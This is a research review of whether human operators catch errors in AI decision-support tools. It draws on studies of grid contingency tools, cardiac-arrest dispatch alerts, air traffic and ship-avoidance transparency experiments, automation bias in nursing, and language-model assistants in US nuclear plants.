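Counting how often people follow wrong advice exaggerates the tool's influence, because some of them would have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes a stricter measure that Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012. It counts only cases in which a person first judges correctly and then switches to the tool's wrong answer. However, this measure requires everyone to answer before seeing the advice. Operators rarely do that in a control room, and committing to a diagnosis first may make them harder to mislead.

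### One engineer and a flawed recommender

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of a prototype called ACAT in a replica grid control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), an American government laboratory. The tool supports contingency analysis, the check for the loss of a single component that TenneT's operators make under the N-1 rule. When the loss of a line or transformer would push the grid outside its limits, ACAT uses a neural network and a search procedure to recommend a series of corrective actions.

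*Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) had only one participant, a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities and had experience of real-time control room operation. After training, he worked through seven scenarios on a simulated grid, each with and without the machine learning tool, and never repeated a scenario on the same day. He had a paper manual and could test a solution on a copy of the grid before applying it. He was free to ignore the tool.

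The tool had a flaw that the researchers had not planted. Operators treat shedding load, or cutting off customers, as a last resort, but the tool recommended it far more readily. It too rarely recommended raising generation, and it never suggested switching lines or starting idle power plants. The engineer noticed that the tool's advice differed from what operators would do, and shed no load in any scenario.

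The team reported that he often disregarded the tool's recommendations, but did not count how many he accepted. In five of the seven scenarios his average trust in the tool was between 1.73 and 2.29 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 3.00 to 3.33 for the written procedures. He was slower with the tool in four scenarios. He said that interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem without it, partly because the tool identified places by number and operators know them by name.

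He could recognise this flaw easily because it broke a rule every grid operator knows. Advice to raise output at the wrong power plant would have looked much more ordinary, and the study does not show whether he would have noticed the error.

He may also have undervalued some good advice. In one scenario, his solution with the tool required about half as much intervention in the grid as his first solution without it (182 against 369 on the researchers' scale), yet his trust stayed low. The researchers took the improvement as evidence that the tool helped, but he had already solved that scenario once, and a repeat without the tool scored 285, so practice probably explains part of it.

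One of his mistakes did not come from following the tool. He found a solution that removed every violation on the copy of the grid. He then left out a step on the main console because he was confident he didn't need it, and some of the violations remained.

*Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments with operations engineering staff on the same type of grid. The researchers scored solutions by how much the person had to adjust equipment such as generators. A person with the tool did better than the tool alone in 83% of scenarios, and at least as well as a person alone in 57%. The engineers usually improved on the tool's advice, but it is much less clear that the tool improved the engineers' own solutions, especially since the 57% includes ties. The scores also don't measure whether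 anyone recognised a bad recommendation. PNNL's *Black Lightning* project, which covers this work, aims to find ways to limit how much errors damage trust in AI, but none of the publications it lists appears to involve giving grid operators deliberately wrong advice.

### Cardiac arrests in Copenhagen

The best test in a working control room concerns emergency calls. When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise it from what the caller says, send help and talk the caller through chest compressions. Copenhagen's emergency service has software that analyses the calls but gives no reasons for its output. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes how a neural network turns the speech into text and a classifier then predicts whether the call concerns a cardiac arrest.

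*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a 16-month randomised trial of this software. The software updated its estimate every second, and when the probability of an arrest passed a threshold, a computer randomly selected whether to show the dispatcher an alert. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore the alert or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician. The software flagged 5,242 eligible calls. The main analysis included the 654 that a national registry confirmed as cardiac arrests and that had no other reason for exclusion, such as a caller who had already begun resuscitation.

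| Outcome | Alert shown | Alert hidden | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 | |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) | 0.15 |
| Mean time to recognition | 1.71 min | 1.70 min | 0.90 |
| Calls with resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) | 0.47 |

None of the differences was significant, although the software detected 85.0% of all 1,110 confirmed arrests in the calls it processed, while the dispatchers recognised 77.5% of them.

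These findings conflict less than they seem to, because an alert helps only when the software detects an arrest that the dispatcher would miss. The trial included only calls that the software had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the arrests in those calls even when they saw no alert. They missed 54 of the 654 arrests in the trial, 22 with an alert on the screen and 32 without.

The trial also had little chance of detecting a realistic benefit. Blomberg and colleagues designed it to detect a difference of ten percentage points, but the group without alerts reached 90.5% recognition, so no tool could have added more than 9.5 points. The counts are compatible with effects ranging from a loss of about two points to a gain of about seven. A gain of two or three points would matter to patients, so the result is only weak evidence that the alerts were useless.

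Cardiac arrests made up 0.7% of the calls, and only 17.8% of the software's alerts were correct, so dispatchers had good reason not to act on an alert at once. They still had to keep asking the same questions to find out whether the patient's heart had stopped. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after it appeared, compared with 22 seconds after it would have appeared when the software hid it.

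Blomberg and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the dispatchers had followed every alert. They would have recognised all 54 missed arrests, but would also have sent 1,519 extra full emergency responses, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised. That would have raised the total number of ambulances sent by 2.7%. The increase is this small because nearly two-thirds of the false alerts came during calls that received the full response anyway. The team regretted not having trained dispatchers more to follow the alerts, and also recommended reducing the false ones. Following every alert might well have been the better policy here, since an unnecessary ambulance usually does less harm than an unrecognised cardiac arrest, but the same policy would be reckless with a grid tool that recommends cutting off customers.

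In the 22 arrests that dispatchers missed despite an alert, they rejected correct advice, or at least did not use it. The trial provides little evidence about the other two mistakes. Its main analysis excluded false alerts, so it does not show how often they misled dispatchers. Dispatchers also had little reason to take the absence of an alert as a sign that there was no arrest, because the trial hid half the alerts and a quarter of all calls went unprocessed when servers were overloaded. If the service fixed the servers and showed every alert, the absence of an alert would be more informative, and dispatchers might start to rely on it.

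False alerts cause problems even when nobody acts on them. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) surveyed 26 air traffic controllers about false warnings of aircraft conflicts. Nineteen reported that the warnings had increased their workload, and ten reported that the warnings had reduced their situational awareness. These are the controllers' own impressions, as the survey did not measure their awareness directly.

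### Experiments with planted errors

No published experiment seems to have given licensed nuclear crews deliberately wrong AI advice. Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Trust*, reviewed 41 papers for Idaho National Laboratory and found that research on trust in language models had not yet addressed the specific risks of running a nuclear plant. The crews in Roth's 1994 study coped with written procedures that did not fit the emergency, which is encouraging, but a written procedure does not contain a diagnosis of the current fault. In the formaldehyde simulator, the AI misdiagnosed one fault but corrected itself after ten seconds, which was too soon to test whether anyone would have noticed the error.

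Air traffic researchers have studied this question more, mostly with simplified tasks. In *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, 24 participants each judged 2,400 times whether aircraft would come too close together, either on their own or with an aid that was right 90% of the time. The researchers fitted a mathematical model of the decision process and concluded that people use advice to hold back the answer that contradicts it. If so, people still look at the aircraft for themselves, but wrong advice makes the correct answer harder to reach.

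A second tool can help people catch the first one's errors, provided the two don't fail together. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) reports a simulated air traffic experiment that combined a lower and a higher degree of automation. The combination could be beneficial if the higher-degree automation failed while the lower-degree automation stayed reliable, but it could do harm if both failed.

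*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* describes a simulation with three eight-minute phases: high automation, low automation, and high automation with malfunctions. Because the malfunctions always came last, any change in the participants during that phase could also be due to tiredness or practice.

The most worrying results come from nursing. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* reports an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged how likely remotely monitored patients were to need urgent care. The more accurate predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%, but the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%. (This figure must use a measure other than the share of correct decisions, which cannot fall by more than 100%.) Performance got worse even though the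 participants could see data that contradicted the prediction.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, published in AI Frontiers, argues that the nurses were making an effort and did not consciously leave the decision to the AI. They did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong, and the AI seems to have changed how they thought about the patients. If that is the mechanism, telling operators to be more careful will not help much.

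Only 12 of the 462 participants were licensed, so it is unclear how far this applies to experienced staff. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias where specialists did tasks that matched their real work. The four studies that found none had all used specialists on suitable tasks. Several of the studies that found bias used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answers. Control-room operators have good reason to check the advice, but they use the same tool for years, which none of these short experiments reproduces.

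### How much is human checking worth?

Even an operator who catches many of a tool's errors may add little if they also reject some correct advice. Let e be the share of the tool's advice that is wrong, d the share of those errors that the operator catches, and r the share of correct advice that the operator wrongly rejects. Then

total error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)r

Suppose a tool gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. An operator who catches 40% of the errors misses 30. If the same operator rejects 2% of the 950 correct recommendations, that adds 19 mistakes, for a total of 49. Reviewing the advice has therefore reduced the error rate only from 5% to 4.9%. If the operator caught 90% of the errors, 5 missed errors and 19 wrong rejections would leave 24 mistakes, or 2.4%.

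These figures are illustrative, not measurements from a control room. The formula assumes that rejecting correct advice always leads to an error and that catching wrong advice always leads to a correct decision.

| Tool alone | Errors caught | Correct advice rejected | Total error with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 2% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 90% | 2% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 90% | 7% | 7.2% |
| 1% | 90% | 2% | 2.1% |
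| 1% | 100% | 2% | 2.0% |

Checking reduces total errors only if d, the share of wrong advice the operator catches, is greater than (1 − e)r/e, where e is the tool's error rate and r is the share of correct advice the operator rejects. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time and the operator rejects 2% of correct advice, the operator has to catch more than 38% of the tool's errors. If the tool is wrong only 1% of the time, the threshold is 198%, which is impossible to reach. Even an operator who caught every error would nearly double the error rate by rejecting correct advice. The more accurate the tool, the less correct advice an operator can reject before checking increases total errors.

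Operators may reject more than 2% of correct advice. In Copenhagen, dispatchers failed to recognise 7% of the cardiac arrests that the software had correctly flagged. That tool was very different, and most of its alerts were false. But if operators rejected 7% of the correct advice from a tool that was right 95% of the time, even those who caught 90% of its errors would be right less often than the tool.

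However, assuming that every wrongly rejected recommendation leads to a mistake is often too harsh on the operator. Grid problems usually have several solutions, and the PNNL engineer mostly found one without the tool. If only a quarter of these rejections led to a mistake, the operator who catches 40% of errors would bring the total down to 3.5%.

Some mistakes also do more harm than others. If accepting wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting correct advice, the operator who caught 40% of the errors but barely changed the total number of mistakes would still reduce the harm by 36%. To know whether its operators are an effective safeguard, a plant therefore has to measure both d and r and decide how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

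### What makes errors harder to catch

A reliable tool gives operators little experience of its errors. An operator who receives 20 recommendations a shift will see about one error per shift if the tool is wrong 5% of the time, but only one every 50 shifts if it is wrong 0.1% of the time. By the time the next error appears, the operator may have forgotten what one looks like, which is one argument for training with planted errors. Participants in the aircraft-conflict experiment received wrong advice one time in ten, so they had far more practice at spotting it than users of a reliable tool would get.

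A tool's errors may also be concentrated in the cases that people find hardest. In one experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants used automated advice to steer one ship clear of another. The closer the ships would have come without intervention, the harder it was to choose the safer turn. The researchers made the advice wrong more often in these difficult cases because they thought real automation would probably behave that way. If an operator catches 90% of errors in easy cases and 40% in hard ones, a test with equal numbers of both would suggest that the operator catches 65% overall. But if four-fifths of the tool's real errors occur in hard cases, the operator catches only 50% of them.

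Time pressure leaves people less time to check advice, but it does not always make them more likely to follow it. The manual in the PNNL study allowed 15 minutes to correct a dangerously low voltage. The engineer thought that operators in an emergency would not have time to translate the tool's numbered locations into names, so they might well ignore its advice and use a familiar procedure. If the advice had been easier to carry out than to check, the same deadline could have made them more likely to accept it. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports conflicting findings about whether time pressure increases automation bias, and suggests that the effect may depend on the task.

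People who have had a chance to see an error may still leave it uncorrected if fixing it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Operators have much more at stake than people labelling data, but their checks can also take far more work, such as sending a field operator across the plant.

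Some errors are almost impossible to catch from the desk because the operator and the tool depend on the same information. If a tank's pressure sensor sticks at 7.9 bar while the real pressure falls to 6 bar, the tool shows no problem, and an operator who checks the display also sees 7.9. Emergency dispatchers have the same problem with callers. *Barriers to recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency medical calls* (Alfsen, Møller and colleagues, 2015) lists earlier findings that recognition is affected by callers' descriptions of signs of life, their emotional state, and the patient's agonal breathing (gasps that can continue after the heart stops). A caller who mistakes those gasps for normal breathing can mislead both the dispatcher and the software.

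An operator can also lose an independent way to check advice when it is most needed. In the hardest PNNL scenario, the grid was close to a blackout and the simulator's own contingency analysis failed to produce a result, so the engineer could not test advice in the usual way before acting on it. He had only the procedures and, when it was available, the tool. He resolved the scenario with the tool and, apart from a very small remaining violation, without it.

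Faults that affect both the tool and the operator limit how many errors careful checking can catch. Suppose one-fifth of a tool's errors come from bad data that the operator also relies on and cannot check. An operator who catches 90% of the remaining errors catches only 72% of the total. With the earlier figures of 5% wrong advice and 2% wrongly rejected, the total error is then 3.3% instead of 2.4%. To catch the errors caused by shared data, the crew needs a measurement from a separate instrument or someone at the tank, because studying the same screen more carefully will not reveal them.

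## Do explanations of the advice help?

A tool that shows its reasons might make its errors easier to catch. Suppose the tool monitoring the gas tank reports a stuck valve and adds that gas is flowing through a line that should be shut. The operator then knows which meter to check before sending anyone to close the valve. But most experiments that tested explanations on working controllers measured whether the controllers accepted the advice or felt they understood it, and few included wrong advice.

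### Accepting advice and checking it

Designers may want an explanation to make operators accept the advice more often, understand how the tool works, know more about the plant, or notice when the tool is wrong. An explanation can achieve one of these aims and fail at another. If the flow meter in the example is faulty, the message describes the tool's reasoning accurately, but the diagnosis of a stuck valve is wrong. The operator learns what the tool relied on but may also become more confident in that diagnosis.

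Acceptance of advice is easy to measure, but it can rise while the operator gets worse at catching the tool's errors. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Without explanations, an operator catches 40% of the errors and rejects 6% of the correct advice, which leaves 30 missed errors and 57 wrong rejections, or 87 mistakes. With a persuasive explanation for each recommendation, the operator catches 20% of the errors and rejects 2% of the correct advice, which leaves 40 missed errors and 19 wrong rejections, or 59 mistakes. The total falls by about a third, but the operator acts on ten more wrong recommendations. If following wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting correct advice, total harm rises by 17%.

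### Three sources of advice, three levels of transparency

The European project MAHALO tested transparency, meaning how far a tool shows the operator what it is doing, why, and with how much certainty. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports the project's 2022 experiment with 34 air traffic controllers. The analysis used data from 32 of them, 18 in Italy with an average of 21 years' experience and 14 in Sweden with an average of 16.5. Two aircraft at the same height were on course to meet, and the tool recommended a new heading for one of them.

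The advice was personal, group or optimised. Each controller had first solved 36 conflicts by hand. The team wanted to train a separate model on each person's solutions but had too little data, so they based the personal advice on patterns in how each controller had solved the same conflict six times. The group advice came from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions. The optimised advice was not based on the controllers' habits. It came from a program that had learned by trial and error to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes.

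At the lowest level of transparency, the controller saw only a line showing the recommended heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would bring the aircraft too close to another. The highest level also added a text explanation that included how far apart the aircraft would pass.

The controllers returned four to six weeks after the first session for 18 short runs, which paired each of two conflicts with all nine combinations of source and transparency. Software handled the routine traffic. The controllers could accept the recommended heading or change it, and those in Sweden could also reject it. The simulator then paused while the controllers rated how much they agreed with the advice, how closely it matched what they would have done, and whether they understood why the system had suggested it.

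Transparency had no significant main effect on any measure. In one of the Italian conflicts, its effect depended on the source of the advice (p = 0.011). More transparency raised agreement with the group advice but lowered agreement with the personal and optimised advice. The source had larger effects, but they were inconsistent.

| Site and conflict | Separation the optimised advice aimed for | Advice that controllers agreed with more |
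|---|---|---|
| Italy, conflict A | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised, over personal and group |
| Italy, conflict B | 7.7 nautical miles | Depended on transparency |
| Sweden, conflict A | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimised, over group |
| Sweden, conflict B | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group, over optimised |

If the personal advice had matched each controller's preferences, it should have done well everywhere. It probably often missed those preferences, because six solutions are few and most controllers did not solve the same conflict the same way each time. Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes a tool more acceptable, but in the first Italian conflict controllers agreed significantly less with the personal advice than with the optimised advice.

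### Why seeing more can lower agreement

The extra information mostly concerned how far apart the aircraft would pass, and controllers have their own preferences about that. The researchers therefore split the controllers at each site into two halves, according to how close their usual separation was to the optimised target. With the most detailed display in the second Italian conflict, the closer half changed the recommended separation by a median of zero, compared with 2.57 nautical miles for the farther half (p < 0.001). In the first Italian conflict, the farther half agreed with the advice more than the closer half when they saw only the line (p = 0.031). With the full explanation, the closer half agreed more, although that difference was not significant (p = 0.094). Some controllers seem to have agreed with the advice until they could see the separation it was based on.

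This account is plausible, but it depends on splitting the controllers into two halves, which the team did after seeing the data. In the second Italian conflict, the controllers on either side of the split were almost the same distance from the target, at about 1.0 and 1.1 nautical miles. With seven measures, two sites, two conflicts and three levels of transparency, the team could make 84 comparisons. About four of those would be significant by chance alone. The team reported 11, so there is probably a real pattern, but some of the individual results may be flukes.

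Lower agreement is not necessarily a bad result. Westin and colleagues argue that transparency should help the controller decide whether the advice suits the situation, which will sometimes lead to disagreement. Their experiment can't show whether transparency helped in this way, because it measured understanding only by asking controllers to rate their own. Those ratings also had little room to improve. In Sweden, when controllers saw only the line, the middle half of the ratings for personal advice already lay between 5 and 6 out of 6.

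The team did not measure situational awareness. The simulator paused after every response, so the researchers could easily have asked where the other aircraft were heading, but they asked only for ratings. A controller could understand why the tool advised turning one aircraft and still have lost track of another. The experiment also did not include deliberately unsafe advice, so controllers who disagreed were usually defending a preference rather than catching an error.

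### Experts who preferred the plain answer

A related project, ARTIMATION, compared more elaborate explanations. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested 21 people, of whom eleven were experts, mostly instructors, and ten were students about to start work in a control centre. Their tool used a genetic algorithm, which starts with many candidate sets of routes and scores each by how long any conflict lasts, how far the aircraft fly, and how many instructions the controller must give. It keeps mostly the best candidates, alters and combines them, and repeats the process many times.

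Participants saw the result in one of three forms. The "black box" showed only the recommended routes and the instructions needed to produce them. The heat map also showed what the algorithm had found during its search, with green for areas where an aircraft could safely fly and red for areas where it would meet another aircraft. The storyboard showed the solution as a sequence of pictures, together with a less efficient alternative and the last solution that would still work if the controller waited.

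For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one of these displays for 30 to 60 seconds, and drew their solution. Participants overall reported understanding the black box better than the storyboard (p = 0.030). All 11 experts preferred the black box, as did six of the ten students. The experts said it was simpler and let them decide sooner. The black box also resembled the displays they already used, and they had little training with the other two, so their preference may partly reflect familiarity.

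The team also recorded brain activity and calculated an index meant to reflect instinctive acceptance. Experts scored higher on this index with the storyboard than with the black box, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.088). Hurter and colleagues suggest that experts might come to accept the storyboard, but a borderline result that contradicts what every expert told them is weak support for this.

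This study also relied on self-ratings of whether the tool had improved participants' situational awareness of the conflict. On a scale where 3 is neutral, the published averages were 3.00 for the black box, 3.11 for the heat map and 3.22 for the storyboard. Students reported significantly more improvement than experts (p < 0.001). The study did not test whether participants knew more about the traffic.

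The interviews are more useful than the ratings because they show what people did with the advice. Experts tended to compare the tool's solution with their own and assume that theirs was better. Students treated the two as equals, and more often said that a mismatch made them doubt their own solution. The experts' habit provides a check on the tool because it requires an independent answer, but it could also lead them to reject better advice. One controller was reluctant to accept a solution that was not his own because he might then be out of the loop and unable to recover quickly.

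Controllers also noticed that the heat map could cover other information on the radar, and they feared that studying an explanation would narrow their attention to one conflict while the rest of the sector changed. A questionnaire on understanding would not detect these practical problems.

### Navigators and ships that avoid collisions

Research on ships has measured awareness more directly. Most of it concerns automation that steers a ship clear of others while a person supervises, so the person decides whether to intervene rather than whether to follow advice. The supervisor needs similar information to someone receiving advice, namely which ships the system has detected, which it has classified as dangerous and what it is set to do next.

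van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments on transparency. The overall trend was towards better awareness and performance without extra workload, both when people responded to a system's proposals and when they supervised it. However, results varied between tasks and displays. More than half the experiments were military, mostly on drones and support for ground troops, and only one concerned nuclear power.

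For van de Merwe's thesis (2024), *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the researchers observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out how they avoid collisions, then developed displays with five navigators. In a controlled experiment with 34 navigators, transparency affected situational awareness and task performance but not mental workload. The University of South-Eastern Norway's *Public defense* (2024) summarises the benefit as better understanding and awareness of the system. For a supervisor, situational awareness includes knowing the system's planned actions, because the system is steering the ship. An operator who controls the plant directly also needs awareness of the plant itself.

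A second maritime project had less consistent results. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) gave nautical students and licensed navigators layers of labels, diagrams and simulations. They tested participants' awareness with SAGAT, a method that pauses the simulation for questions. Participants preferred the layers that helped them project what would happen next. But adding layers did not improve perception, comprehension and projection uniformly, and the researchers saw a tendency towards passive decision-making. People may therefore like a display that helps them anticipate events, and learn from it, but make fewer of the decisions themselves.

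Van de Merwe's thesis suggests that transparency can increase awareness, but the work by Madsen and colleagues suggests that an added layer of transparency may not always do so. Slides by DNV (2023), a ship classification company, draw on Endsley to list possible reasons why explanations fail. Useful information can get lost among the rest, the explanation may be separate from the operator's main display, and it will have little effect if the operator has no means of control. This last problem resembles the complaint that operators cannot guide GridOptions' search for plans.

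### Showing how sure the tool is

A tool can also show a confidence level, which should help the operator judge when to check more carefully. *Transparent systems, opaque results* tested this on 56 psychology undergraduates, using the ship-steering task described in the discussion of hard cases. Only half saw a confidence figure next to each recommendation. The recommendations to turn were correct in 24 of 32 cases.

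| Difficulty of the case | Confidence shown | Advice correct |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 9 of 9 |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 8 of 11 |
| Hard | 65–69% | 7 of 12 |

*Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that students who saw the confidence figure followed wrong advice 60.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for those who did not (p = 0.27). The difference was not significant, so it is not good evidence that showing confidence does harm, but there is no sign that it helped. This may be partly because the figures varied by no more than 15 percentage points, while the advice ranged from always correct to correct in little more than half the cases. Someone who sees 67% on one screen and 77% on the next gets little warning that the first recommendation is far riskier. Showing accurate figures of 58% and 100% would have been a better test.

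An explanation given before the session had more promising results. In the other experiment in the same paper, 72 undergraduates learned beforehand that the tool considered safety, efficiency and the collision regulations, which usually favour turning right. When it correctly recommended a left turn, they followed it 61% of the time, compared with 48% in an earlier study whose tool had ignored the regulations. They followed wrong advice 68% of the time, compared with 85% in the earlier study. Both differences point towards better-calibrated reliance. But the comparison does not show that the explanation caused them, because the researchers had also changed the tool, the two studies used different students, and there were only four wrong recommendations.

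The paper also cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency improved accuracy, speed and situational awareness, and made people depend more on automation. Greater dependence helps if people were rejecting too much good advice, but it is risky if they stop checking the advice. Because the meta-analysis averages across reliable and unreliable tools, staff at a particular plant can't use it to predict which will happen there.

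### One answer, a balanced case or a ranked list

Most of the tools in these experiments gave one recommendation, with or without reasons. A single recommendation is quick to read, but any reasons given all support the same conclusion. If the tool reports that the tank's valve is stuck and gives the unexpected flow as the reason, the operator has to remember without help what else could cause the same readings.

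Evaluative presentation instead gives the evidence for and against several options and leaves the operator to weigh them. For example, the tool might list a stuck valve as one possible diagnosis, supported by a flow meter that shows gas flowing in a line that should be shut, but contradicted by a position sensor that reads "closed". It might also list a faulty flow meter, supported by the same position reading but contradicted by falling tank pressure. The operator sees a contradiction that a single recommendation would have hidden, and has to work on the diagnosis to resolve it. That could preserve comprehension, but it takes longer, and the tool still selects which evidence to include.

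A Spanish air traffic project, TAPAS, tried part of this idea. Valle, Lema and colleagues, in *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, describe software that plans the next day's traffic by delaying flights that would overload a sector. A neural network chooses the delays, and a decision tree trained to imitate it supplies arguments for each decision and counterarguments for a different one. Operational staff considered the explanations appropriate but sometimes found them hard to access, and they did not need the step-by-step account of how the software reached its answer. The trial did not compare arguments on both sides with arguments on one side, so it is weak evidence for evaluative presentation. Because the tree only imitates the network, it can also give a convincing reason that was not the basis for the network's decision.

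In TAPAS, controllers handling live conflicts also saw a list of possible instructions, ranked by how likely each was to solve the conflict. They said they would prefer to see one solution by default and search for others if they wanted them. They tended to accept a proposal that solved the conflict even when they disagreed with it. Outside aviation, *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness* (Daronnat, 2022) found that descriptive explanations had a more positive effect on participants than prescriptive ones. The participants were not operators, so the finding may not apply well to a controller who has seconds to choose.

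*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes an interface that ranks possible faults instead of actions. It is designed for crews to use before they choose a procedure for an abnormal event. One panel shows the most likely condition and its procedure. When the operator selects it, the interface lists other candidates with a confidence level for each, and choosing one updates the rest of the screen. A second panel shows how much time remains before the reactor trips.

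The interface provides two kinds of evidence about the diagnosis. A diagram of the plant colours the systems the AI relied on most. A table shows whether the plant meets each condition for entering the written procedure, and flags any faulty instruments. Selecting any item brings up the readings behind it and their trends. The table is probably more useful for catching errors, because its conditions come from the procedure and not from the AI. If the AI diagnoses a leak but two of the procedure's three entry conditions are not met, the operator has a reason to doubt the diagnosis without understanding the model.

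A list of candidate faults can omit the real cause, however much detail it gives. Cho and Lee note that diagnostic models can behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training data. Suppose a model assigns 70% to a stuck valve, 20% to a lost gas supply and 10% to a drifting sensor. These add up to 100% because the model covers no other faults. If there is a 20% chance that the real cause is something else, the chance of a stuck valve is 0.8 × 70%, or 56%. A ranked list can therefore look more complete than it is, so it should include "none of these".

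Operators will also see only the top answer unless they open the list. That suits the TAPAS controllers' preference, but a crew in a hurry could treat the top answer as the only recommendation. Cho and Lee have so far only designed the interface. They plan to connect it to a plant simulator and measure operators' awareness, response time and accuracy.

### The time it takes to read

If a crew has three minutes to decide what to do about a leaking gas tank, an explanation that takes 90 seconds to read uses half of that time. Such explanations would have to prevent serious mistakes fairly often to be worth the delay. In planning work, such as choosing tomorrow's switching on a power grid, a 90-second delay hardly matters.

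The controllers in TAPAS drew the same distinction. During live traffic they mainly wanted to know which aircraft were in conflict, how much time was left, how close they would pass, the best solution, and when the diverted flight could return to its plan. Almost all of this describes the situation and the effect of acting, rather than the tool's reasoning. They valued explanations in training, but rarely looked at them again once they understood how the software approached the problem. Valle and colleagues conclude that users needed to trust the system more than they needed explanations from it.

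Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, draw similar lessons from MAHALO and ARTIMATION. They recommend transparency for tasks without tight time limits, and argue that an effective tool doesn't necessarily need it. But a person responsible for catching errors has to judge whether the tool is right this time, which its past record can't show. They also recommend more transparency when the controller and the tool disagree, but this can happen when there is least time to read. Finally, they recommend giving advice before the controller has decided what to do. This may save time, but it removes the independent answer that ARTIMATION's experts used as a check.

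A short display of facts the operator can verify would ease this conflict better than a longer account of the tool's reasoning. For the tank, the display would show the unexpected flow, an independent reading to compare with it, and the time left. Written reasons take longer to check and can be just as convincing when they are wrong, which is likely to be a bigger problem when a language model writes them.

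TAPAS did include some failures. When the software malfunctioned while solving conflicts automatically, the controllers noticed in every run and took over. Valle and colleagues expected this of well-trained controllers and report no comparison with a plainer display, so it is unclear whether transparency helped. The controllers doubted that they would keep the skill to take over after years of only monitoring.

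## What changes when the tool is a language model?

GridOptions and the formaldehyde tool each produced one kind of output, such as a list of switching plans or a recommended setting. A language-model tool can respond in ordinary sentences to almost any question an operator types. This saves the operator from searching through screens and files, but the response covers only what the operator asked about and can sound just as confident when it is wrong. As of late 2026, the language-model tools used in American nuclear plants mostly search documents. Tools meant to diagnose faults or operate equipment are largely research systems, and their developers have mainly tested the software rather than how people perform when using it.

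### Assistants for the paperwork

Nearly all of the 94 US reactors have had the chance to adopt AI this year, and most have done so, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). But the article stresses that the language models behind two of the main products, NIVA and Nuclearn's, "don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

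NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, was built by the startup Atomic Canyon with three industry organisations. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes one part that answers questions using regulations, standards and technical reports, and another that searches records of past events at plants. Plants piloted both for six months before the launch in August, and the early users included Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors. NIVA helps people find and use documents, although Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes it as a help to "plant operators". Nuclearn's products also help staff search records, as well as file paperwork with the government.

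A third part of NIVA would be closer to control-room work. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) describes a troubleshooting assistant that would help plan the response to degraded components or system conditions. Such a plan depends on a diagnosis, so a mistake could matter much more than a poor document search. The module was due in the second quarter of 2026 according to Austin's March timetable, but in August it was still in development, with a pilot due later in the year.

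Document assistants can also affect operators indirectly. Suppose an engineer asks how other plants dealt with a sticking valve, and the assistant finds a record about a different valve model. If the engineer doesn't notice, the resulting work instruction reaches the control room with no sign that AI was involved. Operators may also encounter AI in training. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that Nuclearn and the simulator company GSE Solutions are adding it to nuclear simulators.

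Developers of grid assistants aim more directly at the control room. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) compares several research systems. aLLarMa helps interpret alarms by looking up how alarms and equipment are related. eGridGPT checks a language model's output on a digital twin, a computer model that tracks the real grid, and includes a step for a person to validate the result. Mylonas and colleagues found no description of a mechanism in eGridGPT that would block an action until someone approved it.

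### Answering from documents

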